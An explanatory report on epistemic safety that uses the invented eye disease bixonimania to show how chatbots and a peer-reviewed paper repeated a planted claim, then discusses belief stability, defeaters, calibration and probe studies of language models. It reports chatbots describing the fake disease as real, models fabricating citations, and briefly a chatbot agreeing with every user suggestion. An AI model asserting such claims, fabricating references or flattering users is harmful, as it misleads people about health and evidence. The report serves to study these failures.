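# Epistemic safety for AI systems: recognising unstable claims and false authority in text

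## What are unstable claims and false authority?

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all run on language models. Much of the text a language model takes in and produces consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false. A claim is unstable when a small, reasonable change in the evidence, the date or the wording would leave too little support to believe it. A claim has false authority when a citation, a credential, an institution's name or a confident tone makes it look better supported than it is. Claims about bixonimania, an eye disease that does not exist, were unstable and had false authority.

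### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up the disease with her team in early 2024. It supposedly gave people pink eyelids from the blue light of screens. Osmanovic Thunström had been teaching students where language models' training text comes from, and she wanted a case that anyone could trace through the system from start to finish, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The team put two blog posts on Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

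She chose the signs of authority deliberately. She invented a university because universities rank highly as sources, and a researcher, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, because a named researcher at a credible institution counts for more than a company. The name translates roughly as "lying loser". She used the blog posts to make the word appear in several places.

The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went up on 26 April. It puts the prevalence at roughly 1 in 90,000 and reports software that detects the disease with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May and has the form of a randomised controlled trial. Over four weeks, pigmentation supposedly rose by 15% in people exposed to blue light and by less than 2% in the control group, with a p-value below 0.001. Three of the listed contributors have both an MD and a PhD.

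The team made little effort to hide the fabrication. Right after the 92% figure, the first paper calls this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". One of its references is labelled "Fictional Reference", and its acknowledgements thank a professor at The Starfleet Academy for her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The trial recruited "Fifty made-up individuals" with money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. Other signs take a little knowledge to spot. The trial reports results for Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, while the real scale runs from I to VI, and both papers place blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. However, the first paper's abstract contains none of the jokes, so a person or program that read only the abstract would have seen an ordinary-looking report on a rare skin disorder.

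Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats the chatbot answers that the journal *Nature* had published. In April 2024 Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these questions named the disease, while others mentioned only eyelid colour and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described just the symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first, and bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her hours at a screen. These individual answers show that the failure happens, but not how often.

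The answers did not become more consistent over time either. In March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it described the disease as real, as Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

People were fooled too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM) and found that those with more severe cases had more screen time. Its discussion goes directly from that finding to the sentence "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", citing the fake trial. The reference list includes the trial's title, which ends with the words "an RCT with an r-BS design".

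*Cureus* retracted the article in 2026 after *Nature* contacted the journal. According to Tangermann, the retraction notice mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". On 10 April 2026, Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content", almost two years after posting it.

Sources differ on why a dermatologist would cite the preprints. Smithsonian magazine concludes that the scientists who did so had not read them. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an essay on AI in scientific discovery, blames researchers who relied on AI-generated output. Either explanation fits the *Cureus* article. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation then strengthened the hoax, because chatbots could now find the disease in a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible, but she offers no before-and-after comparison.

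### Missing support and the appearance of support

Bixonimania combined two faults that often occur separately. The claim had no support, since no patient ever had the disease and no trial took place, yet it seemed well supported because the papers looked like medical research. A forum post saying that screens turn your eyelids pink would have been just as unsupported, but most readers would have dismissed it. A true statement can also have an invented reference, and a reader who trusts the statement because of that reference trusts it for a bad reason.

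Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes a public event in Cambridge where four people presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two faults appeared in different speakers. Jack was an actor with false credentials as a climate researcher. Joyce was a real researcher presenting her own project, but she had falsified the results. Ada, who works for a non-profit that broadcasts health information by radio, and Sarah, an astrophysicist, were both honest. The audience cast the most votes against Ada and Sarah and the fewest against Jack and Joyce. One person found Ada's data "too good to be true". Another thought that galactic archaeology, Sarah's field, had too cool a name to exist.

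Four speakers at one festival event are not much evidence about audiences in general. But regardless of the vote count, a check of Joyce's credentials would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in her data.

Technical vocabulary can make a claim seem authoritative, much as a credential does. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* uses the term "clinical language shielding" for wrapping false health claims in medical terms, plausible reasoning and invented references, so that readers judge the language instead of the content. For example, the fake trial's title uses "Periorbital Hyperpigmentation on the Palpebrae" to mean dark skin around the eyes, on the eyelids.

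An unstable claim, on the other hand, may be honest. The first casualty figure after an earthquake often changes within hours, and a news report that gives the time and the source presents it fairly. The same figure can mislead readers if someone repeats it a week later without the time. Bixonimania is an extreme case of an unstable claim because all its support depended on a handful of planted pages. Philosophers define a stable belief, roughly, as one that keeps a high probability when new information comes in.

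### How a language model comes to assert something

To train a language model, a company first gathers text, much of it from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007, is a major supplier. The model receives a stretch of this text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares the prediction with the text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right piece gets a slightly higher probability next time. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model gives high probability to sentences that resemble those in its training text. This favours true sentences only indirectly, to the extent that people write them more often than false ones. Companies then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which changes its tone and which questions it declines.

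AI systems are more easily misled about rare words, because there is little other text to outweigh false claims. The web has millions of pages on conjunctivitis, so a few bad ones make little difference. Osmanovic Thunström had expected her few mentions of bixonimania to disappear in the mass of data, but the web had practically nothing on it before 2024, so almost every sentence containing the word came from the hoax.

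Training takes weeks or months and companies do it in batches, as the technology magazine Stuff explains, so a model's knowledge stops at some date. Early consumer chatbots answered mainly from what they had learned in training, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026), and companies later added web search. In this process, called retrieval, the system searches for pages relevant to the question and adds text from them to the model's input, and the model uses that text to answer the question. Chatbots do not always search when they should, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes their decisions about searching as inconsistent.

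In the last step, generation, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, the system picks one, and the process repeats until the answer ends. A sentence that begins "Bixonimania is a condition caused by" needs a cause to follow, and the model will produce a likely one whether or not it has a source. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces weighing evidence, and argues that generative systems have no internal place to test or withdraw a claim. That argument seems too strong for a system that looks up a source or runs a calculation before it answers. It fits the generating step alone much better, because the procedure is the same for true and false sentences.

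Live search is a better explanation for the April 2024 answers about bixonimania than training data and Common Crawl, which are Osmanovic Thunström's main explanation. The first preprint was online for only the last five days of that month, and the second did not yet exist. The blog posts were only weeks old, too recent for a company to have trained and released a model on them. Copilot may not have needed search to call the disease "intriguing and relatively rare", since a model could guess that from a question containing an unfamiliar disease name. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence of search because it mentioned blue light, which a model would be unlikely to guess from the name. By 2026, models could have picked up the claim from either training data or live search.

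The same faults appear when nobody has planted anything. A passage in academic style usually continues with a reference, so a model asked to write one will tend to supply a reference. The paper it names may not exist, in which case the model itself has produced false authority. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of published biomedical papers that found suspected fabrications, including 18 of the 30 references in one article on urinary surgery. The titles and authors looked plausible, but the identifiers led to unrelated papers.

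A model may draw on text that another model wrote, because retrieval fetches pages and a growing number of them contain earlier answers from chatbots. Axios reports simulations in which models that drew on AI-generated reference material became increasingly likely to give the same recommendations. The simulations are only suggestive, because they concern recommendations rather than facts and come from Graphite, a firm that sells advice on visibility in AI search.

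### Words for confidence and doubt

Credence is the probability that a person or system gives to a claim: someone who thinks rain tomorrow exactly as likely as no rain has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. Credence ought to move with the evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which examines whether language models' confidence does so, writes H for the claim, E for the evidence and θ for background knowledge. In that notation, E supports H when

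P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ),

that is, when the claim is more probable with the evidence than without it. A careful reader who knew only the abstract of the first bixonimania paper might reasonably raise their credence in the disease a little. On reaching the words "this entire paper is made up", the same reader should drop it to almost nothing.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that are true at that confidence. If it gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty of them are correct. Calibration describes many answers together, so a single wrong answer at 80% confidence does not show that a system is poorly calibrated.

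A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a statement, like "probably" in ChatGPT's "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". Seifried (2026), in *What if AI Knew When to Say “I Don’t Know”?*, complains that models produce phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "Please verify" constantly, sometimes appropriately and often not. Abstention means declining to answer because confidence is too low. For example, a chatbot abstains if it replies that it has found no reliable source on bixonimania and does not describe the disease.

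An authority cue is a feature of a text that suggests its claims can be trusted, such as the letters "MD PhD" after Izgubljenovic's name. Most cues are useful, since people with medical degrees know more medicine than people without them. A cue becomes false authority when the support it suggests is missing, as it was here because neither the doctor nor the degree existed.

### What "epistemic safety" means

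AI researchers have no settled definition of epistemic safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes defining AI safety in general as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief, and researchers who combine the two ideas do so in quite different ways.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) examines whether a system remains correctable while it learns and modifies itself, a property it calls teachability. Teachability differs from truthfulness, because a system that accepts every correction could still recommend treatment for bixonimania until someone corrects it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes a property closer to this report's topic, "epistemic integrity". A system has it if users and institutions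 can still judge what is known, how well evidence supports it and how much confidence it deserves.

Other work uses the term "trustworthiness" instead. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) defines it by competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) calls for humility, meaning that a system shows its limits when someone is deciding whether to rely on it, and access, meaning that users can inspect and contest the basis of an answer. It adds that citations alone do not provide access. The *Cureus* article supports this point. Its reference list had a working link to the fake trial, but the sentence about bixonimania still got through peer review. Philosophers also use "safety" in a related but narrower technical sense, in which a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false.

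Here epistemic safety means avoiding false or overconfident belief, both in the system and in the people who read its output. A system's "belief" is the credence it gives to a claim, and the term implies nothing about an inner life. The definition covers both system and readers because a model may state a claim flatly despite giving it low probability, and a reader may take a hedged answer as certain. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* cites studies in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations and adding explanations did not reliably help.

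If the definition is taken literally, a chatbot that refused every medical question would count as perfectly safe. It would never have said bixonimania was real, but it would also never have told anyone with sore pink eyes about conjunctivitis. Any sensible measure therefore has to count the good answers a system withholds as well as the bad ones it gives.

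## What makes a claim unstable?

People may call a claim unreliable because it is false, improbable, unstable or true only by luck, but these are different properties. Whether a claim is false depends on the world, and whether it is improbable depends on the evidence someone has now. Whether it is unstable depends on how further evidence would affect its support, and whether it is true only by luck depends on how a person came to believe it.

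"Smith will win the election" is an unstable claim when Smith is ahead but one large city has yet to report. Forecasters give Smith an 80% chance, and the claim may well be true. But poor early figures from the city would lower that chance below 50%, and nobody can rule out such figures yet. An unstable claim differs from a false one, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (the capital is Canberra). It also differs from an improbable one, such as "Ticket 4,071 will win" in a lottery with a million tickets, which will still be true if that ticket comes up.

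The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates truth by luck with an example from Bertrand Russell. A person looks at a clock that shows noon and concludes that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a sensible reason for the belief, since most clocks work, but if they had looked five minutes later, they would have formed a false belief.

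### Leitgeb's stability theory

The simplest way to connect belief with probability is to say that a person believes a claim when their credence in it is above a set threshold. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. It can lead to inconsistent beliefs, for example when someone draws one ball from a bag of ten, each with a different number. The claim that the ball is not number 7 has a probability of 0.9, and so does the matching claim about every other number. With a threshold of 0.8, a person would believe all ten claims, which together imply that the ball has none of the ten numbers.

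The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb adds a demand for stability. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, summarise his condition: a belief has to stay above the threshold given any statement that the believer does not already disbelieve. With X for the claim and r for the threshold,

X is stable if P(X | Y) > r for every Y that the believer does not rule out.

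Here P(X | Y) is the probability of X once the believer learns Y. The test does not include learning outright that X is false, because someone who believes X has ruled out whatever contradicts it, and because no belief could pass a test that included this.

Two claims can have the same probability and still differ in stability. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the believer rules out only the outcomes in which the claim is false. Someone posts a letter on Monday. It will arrive on Tuesday with probability 0.6, on Wednesday with probability 0.3, and never with probability 0.1, so "the letter will arrive" has a probability of 0.9. The worst news the sender could get, short of hearing that the letter is lost, is that it did not come on Tuesday. That leaves Wednesday and never:

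0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

This is still above 0.5, so the belief is stable.

"The ball is not number 7" also has a probability of 0.9, but it is true in nine outcomes of 0.1 each and false in a tenth. The worst news here is that the ball is one of two numbers, say 3 or 7:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5.

Since 0.5 is not above the threshold, the belief fails.

The same calculation works for any claim. The worst news rules out every outcome in which the claim is true except the least probable one, and leaves all the outcomes in which it is false. If the least probable true outcome has probability a, and the false outcomes have a total probability of b, credence can fall as low as a / (a + b). With a threshold of 0.5, a claim therefore passes only if a is larger than b, which means that each outcome in which it is true must be more probable than all the outcomes in which it is false combined.

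In a lottery with a million tickets, "my ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.999999, but its worst value is still 0.5, and adding more tickets doesn't raise it. Many people would agree with the verdict, since they hesitate to say they know their ticket will lose before they see the result.

*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life, and a small change to the letter example shows how that could happen. If we divide Wednesday into six delivery slots with a probability of 0.05 each, the least probable true outcome becomes 0.05. The worst value is then 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33, and the belief fails, even though nothing about the post has changed. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on which possibilities a person is distinguishing. A sender who cares only about the day can ignore the slots. That seems reasonable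 for letters, but the possibilities behind almost any everyday belief can be divided finely enough to make it fail, and the theory does not specify which division is right.

The definition of an unstable claim relaxes the test by counting only small, reasonable changes, which makes sense for judging claims in text. A late train could easily delay a letter, but few people will ever hear that a ball is either 3 or 7. Dies and colleagues relax the test differently, by scoring a belief on the share of statements that leave it above the threshold. They imagine a language model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile, although the two beliefs look equally strong on their own.

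### Defeaters

Philosophers call information that takes away a belief's support a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop trusting the evidence for the claim, and it need not be evidence for or against the claim itself.

Suppose a shopper sees shoes that look red in a showroom. If the box is labelled "white", that rebuts the belief that the shoes are red. If a shop assistant mentions that the overhead lights are red, that undercuts the belief, because white shoes and red shoes would both look red under those lights. The shopper should then go back to whatever they would have thought about the shoes' colour without seeing them. A defeater can also be defeated, for example if the assistant was talking about a different room.

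The words "this entire paper is made up" in the first bixonimania paper were an undercutting defeater. They removed the paper's value as evidence, even for any true statements it made about real skin conditions. A search of hospital records that found no patient with the disease would have been a rebutting defeater.

A claim can be unstable before anyone finds evidence that undermines it. Under Leitgeb's test, a belief's stability depends on what would happen to it if new information came in. Suppose a shopper believes a shirt is red because it looks red, and the shop assistant who could tell them about the red lights is at lunch. The red lights can already count against the shopper's belief, as long as the shopper hasn't ruled them out.

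### Could the belief easily have been false?

Someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, noon, does not know that it is noon, even if nobody ever checks the clock. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard explain this with the safety condition on knowledge, under which a person knows something only if a belief formed in that way could not easily have been false.

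Philosophers make "easily" more precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A world is close if it differs only a little from the actual one. In one close world, the person looks at the stopped clock at five past twelve and wrongly believes that it is noon, so the actual belief is unsafe. Williamson allows no false belief in any close world, while Pritchard allows a few in the more distant of the close worlds but none in the closest.

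An outcome can be improbable and still be close, in the sense that it could easily have happened. Pritchard (2020) points out in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology* that someone who loses the lottery could easily have won, despite the enormous odds, because only a few balls had to fall differently. So if a ticket holder relies only on the odds to conclude that the ticket lost, that belief is unsafe. The same belief is normally safe if it is based on reading the winning numbers in an established newspaper.

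Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, likewise holds that safety is "modal, not probabilistic", meaning it concerns what could easily have happened, not how likely it was. One of his arguments, based on the ordinary idea of danger, is that safety cannot just mean low risk. Someone who is safe from every possible attacker is safe from attack, but many small risks of attack can add up to a large one.

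A lucky guess can meet the condition when the claim is a necessary truth, one that could not have been false in any circumstances. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* describes a mathematician who believes that an ordinary coin is an oracle. She decides that heads will mean Fermat's Last Theorem is true and tails will mean it is false. The coin lands heads, so she believes the theorem. Her belief meets the condition because the theorem could not have been false, even though she reached it by luck.

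The usual reply is to judge the method as well as the claim. If the coin had landed tails, the same method would have led her to believe the theorem was false, so she could easily have been wrong. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* suggests that a belief is safe only if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question.

That rule handles the coin but not a broken calculator. Sam's calculator labels every number prime. He picks a number at random, it happens to be prime, and he believes the calculator. He could not easily have been wrong about whether that number is prime, because the calculator never labels a number "not prime". *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* argues that his belief also partly answers the wider question of which numbers are prime, which he could easily have got wrong. A chatbot that agrees with every suggestion from its user has the same fault,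 which is hidden whenever the user happens to be right.

The reply works, but someone has to decide how broadly to describe the question or the method. "Using one's eyes" covers seeing a pencil from a metre away and from across a field, and only the first is reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem. *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's version still has a problem with necessary truths, even though it takes the basis of a belief into account.

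The word "close" is also vague. In one example, Jones is driving through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at a real one. His belief that he sees a barn appears unsafe because he could easily have looked at a fake. This is less clear if all the fakes were too far away for him to reach. Williamson accepts that in some cases people will decide whether an error was close by first deciding whether the person had knowledge, so the safety condition cannot settle those cases on its own.

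A safe belief, meaning one that could not easily have been false, may also fall short of knowledge. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* gives the example of a prisoner in a maximum-security jail who wrongly thinks that friends are about to free him. He tosses a coin to learn whether it will happen tomorrow and concludes from the result that it will not. His belief that he will be in prison tomorrow night is safe, but he has no good reason for it.

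The philosopher Juan Comesaña offers a case of knowledge without safety. Andy is giving a party at a house on the left-hand road and has asked Judy to stand at a crossroads and direct guests there. He wants to avoid Michael, so if Michael turns up, Judy will give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house on the right-hand road. A guest who nearly came disguised as Michael asks Judy the way, and she sends him left. He seems to know where the party is, yet he could easily have worn the disguise, heard the same directions and been wrong. A defender of safety can reply that he does not know, or that the disguise would have changed the method by which he formed his belief, but neither reply is obviously right.

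These objections matter more for defining knowledge than for assessing text. A reader can still usefully ask how else a writer might have come to make the same claim, and whether the claim would then have been false.

### Where instability comes from

Too little evidence is the most familiar source of instability. A treatment that helped 9 of 10 patients has the same 90% success rate as one that helped 900 of 1,000. If the next three patients in each trial get no benefit, the rate falls to 69% in the small trial but only to 89.7% in the large one.

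Counting observations can mislead, however. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that four or fewer fifth powers of positive whole numbers could never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Evidence is thin, in the sense that matters here, when the next observation could easily change the conclusion. A single counterexample was sufficient evidence against the conjecture. Anyone with a calculator can check it, and no number of failed searches for a second one would make the conjecture true.

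A claim can remain unstable despite a lot of evidence if the evidence conflicts. Suppose independent studies of a drug each give the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the drug works. A reader who starts with a credence of 0.5 will have a credence of 0.8 after one positive study. The credence will also be 0.8 after six positive and five negative studies, because five results on each side cancel out. In both cases, one more negative study would return it to 0.5, so the ten extra studies have not made the claim more stable.

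The case is harder when the studies only appear to conflict. If every study were right 80% of the time, a split of six results against five would be odd, and a careful reader would look for a difference between the studies. Perhaps the drug works in patients under fifty but not in older ones, and the studies recruited different age groups. "The drug works" is then unstable, because the next study could support or contradict it depending on its patients' ages. The narrower claim that the drug works in patients under fifty may be quite stable. Formal scales for grading medical evidence take such inconsistencies into account.

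A claim can also lose its support as time passes. "The museum is open today" may be wrong tomorrow, and readers can't tell from an undated text whether it still applies. Claims about the future are harder to assess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who read in a newspaper in May 2009 that London would host the 2012 Olympics. The belief turned out to be true, but the British economy might have collapsed and prevented the Games. Whether that possible world counts as close depends on how similar it was to the real one when the reader formed the belief, even if the two differed greatly later. In May 2009 they may have been very similar, and if so, the belief was unsafe.

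In 2019, newspaper readers had evidence that Tokyo would host the Olympics in 2020. The pandemic moved the Games to 2021, so that belief was false, but nothing in the reports would have distinguished it from a similar belief that turned out to be true. The claim "In 2019 the organisers planned to hold the Games in 2020" remains true, because it is limited to what the evidence supported and includes the date.

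Some claims are unstable because their truth depends on how a word is defined. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and "the solar system has nine planets" became false although the solar system had not changed. Readers can look up the official definition of "planet", but no organisation decides what "bald" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man called Pollock, who has nineteen hairs on his head. He is bald if the word means having fewer than twenty hairs, but he would not be if people used it slightly differently, to mean having fewer than eighteen. More evidence about his head cannot settle whether he is bald. "Pollock has nineteen hairs" avoids this problem, but it may not answer the question being asked. Dies and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, whose beliefs about word definitions were less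 stable than their beliefs about the locations of cities.

### Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A claim may also depend on an unproved assumption. Computer scientists saw a large-scale example in October 2026, when the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) turned out to be false.

The hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem consists of a list of conditions on n variables, each of which can be true or false. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables, and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values meets every condition. Trying every assignment can take 2ⁿ attempts, a number that doubles with each added variable. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT has this kind of growth in the worst case, needing at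 least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed number c greater than zero that is the same for all algorithms.

Researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to show that many other problems were hard. One is finding a clique, a group of k people in a network of n who all know one another. Checking every group of k people takes roughly nᵏ steps. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that ETH implied this method was essentially the best possible, meaning that no algorithm could replace the exponent k with something that grows more slowly.

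OpenAI then released an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is roughly 2 to a power proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n).

The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c. ETH is therefore false. OpenAI also provided a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

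The theorem "if ETH is true, finding cliques is hard" is still correct, but because ETH is false, the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe that finding cliques is hard. The failure of ETH doesn't show that the problem is easy either. Computational Complexity notes that this failure does not make ETH's implications false. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every difficult problem. For example, it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

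Some invented numbers show how far credence could fall. Suppose a researcher gave ETH a probability of 0.9 and thought that, if it were false, finding cliques would still be hard with probability 0.5. Her credence that finding cliques was hard would have been

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95.

After the refutation it drops to 0.5.

At a threshold of 0.5, Leitgeb's test would have warned her only if she had kept open the possibility that ETH was false. The test would then have included the news that ETH was false, and her belief about cliques would have failed. If she had taken ETH for granted, the test would have left that news out, so the lowest value would have been 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95, and the belief would have passed easily. This is why assumptions shared by a whole field are dangerous: hardly anyone tests what would happen without them.

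"Finding cliques is hard if ETH is true" was a stable claim before October 2026 and still is. A summary that left out "if ETH is true" made an unstable claim from the same theorem.

### Stable falsehoods

A false claim can be stable if its believers explain away the evidence against it. A man who thinks his government is hiding the crash of a secret aircraft may expect officials to deny the crash whether or not it happened, so a denial does not change his credence. He may explain missing wreckage as part of the cover-up and treat every witness who saw nothing as a liar. No evidence he is likely to meet will then lower his credence below the threshold for belief. Leitgeb's theory allows this because it tests a belief against the believer's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong.

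A false claim can seem stable even when nobody is stubbornly defending it. If a reference book prints the wrong birth year for a minor composer and every later book copies it, a reader who checks five of them will find the same year each time and become more confident. The claim looks very stable because the only record that could correct it is a parish register that no one has opened.

In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked language models for the birth dates of 128 people from Wikipedia, using 32 slightly different wordings for each person. The July 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the right date in 54.4% of its answers overall, but when all 32 wordings produced the same date, that date was right 90.8% of the time. Falcon-7B, a much smaller model, gave one consistent date for each of 20 people and was right about only one of them. Consistency across wordings can therefore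 be informative in one system and nearly worthless in another, though the percentages are of historical interest because today's models are far more capable.

Stability is evidence of truth only to the extent that true claims are stable more often than false ones, so before treating a stable claim as true, a reader needs to know whether the checks it survived could have exposed an error. If a small change in wording or one plausible new result would overturn a claim, a writer has good reason not to state it flatly, even if it later proves true.

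Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition is helpful here. It says that a person knows a claim only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The man with the secret aircraft fails this condition, and so does the reader of the copied reference books. The condition has a serious problem as a definition of knowledge. A brain in a vat given the illusion of a normal life would still believe that it was not a brain in a vat, so under this condition nobody could know that they are not one. Nozick had to accept that people can know they have hands without knowing that they are not handless brains in vats, even though the second follows from the first.

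Sensitivity avoids that problem when it is used to choose the next check. If the reference books had the wrong birth year, a sixth book would probably repeat it, but the parish register would show a different one.

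## How stable are a language model's own judgements of truth?

Before researchers can test whether a language model's judgements are stable, they need to find out what the model treats as true. They can show it a sentence such as "The city of Surat is located in India" and ask whether it is true, false or neither, but the answer may depend on the wording of the question and on the earlier conversation.

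The other way is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each of the model's layers computes for every piece of text. Researchers collect the activations for thousands of sentences that they know to be true or false, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and then apply it to new sentences. A sentence that the probe labels true counts as something the model believes, even if it is false. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell found in 2023 that such a classifier predicted the truth of statements better than the probability the model gave to their words.

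A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates true sentences from false ones, but the model may not use this information when it answers. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with truth in its training sentences, such as how common a phrase is.

### Invented cities and real ones

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to 21 open models. Its framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), covers the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the definitions of words. Besides true and false statements, it includes statements about things that do not exist. Some come from well-known fiction, like "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", about the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Others use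 names that a program built from letter pairs common in real names, like "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

In the prompting test, the researchers put 100 of these statements before a question about a real fact, as background the model was meant to take as true. They counted a retraction each time a model stopped accepting a true statement that it had accepted without the background. If a model accepts 600 true statements without the background and only 300 of those with it, its retraction rate is 0.5.

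With the unfamiliar names, the median model retracted 51% or 53% of its true beliefs about cities, depending on the set of names. With statements from fiction it retracted 27%, or 17% when the fiction included only statements that are correct within their stories. For word definitions, the rates were 49% and 67% with unfamiliar names, and 34% and 29% with fiction. The difference was smaller for medicine.

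For the probe test, the researchers retrained the probe with the invented statements labelled as true and checked whether it still classified real facts as true. It nearly always did, with retractions below 2% for cities, 4% for medicine and 8% for definitions.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two tests change different things. Retraining the probe moves the line it draws but leaves the model's activations for "Surat is in India" unchanged. Prompting changes the model's input and therefore its activations. The probe results therefore show that real facts are easy to separate from inventions, but not that the model's internal state stays stable when the prompt contains a hundred strange sentences. Some of the retractions in the prompting test may also reflect confusion about the task, since a long list of towns that do not exist may make "neither true nor false"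 a more likely answer to any question about a town.

Norminsk does more damage than Bikini Bottom, which Dies and colleagues attribute to familiarity, meaning how likely related claims are to have appeared in the model's training data. A plausible mechanism is that the training text contains a great deal about SpongeBob, most of which makes clear that Bikini Bottom is a cartoon town, so a model can treat a claim about it as true without changing its judgements about real geography. No text marks Norminsk as fiction. To a model it resembles a real but obscure town, and if all claims about such towns count as true, known facts become harder to distinguish from plausible strings of letters.

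The study provides stronger evidence for the link with familiarity than for any particular mechanism. One set of invented names copied the letter patterns of the fictional names but still caused more retractions for cities and definitions, so odd spelling is unlikely to explain the difference. The models also gave the invented names lower probabilities, which is consistent with the names being unfamiliar. But the researchers could not inspect the training text, and familiar fiction differs from random names in other ways, including how much sense it makes.

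The retracted facts included rare or obscure concepts in 15 of the 21 models, borderline statements such as "A violin is a string" in 12, and ambiguous names in 10. An example of an ambiguous name is Lima, a city in Ohio with a much more famous namesake in Peru. The researchers used another language model to find these themes and then reviewed them, so the themes are leads for further work rather than firm categories.

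### A score for stability

P-StaT disturbs a model's beliefs with inventions from outside. The graded measure from Dies and colleagues, which relaxes Leitgeb's condition, instead tests each belief against other statements that the model accepts or leaves open. With X for the belief, Y for another statement and r for the threshold, the score is

γ(X) = (number of statements Y for which P(X | Y) > r) / (number of statements Y).

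A belief that stays above the threshold for 1,091 of 1,212 other statements therefore scores 0.90.

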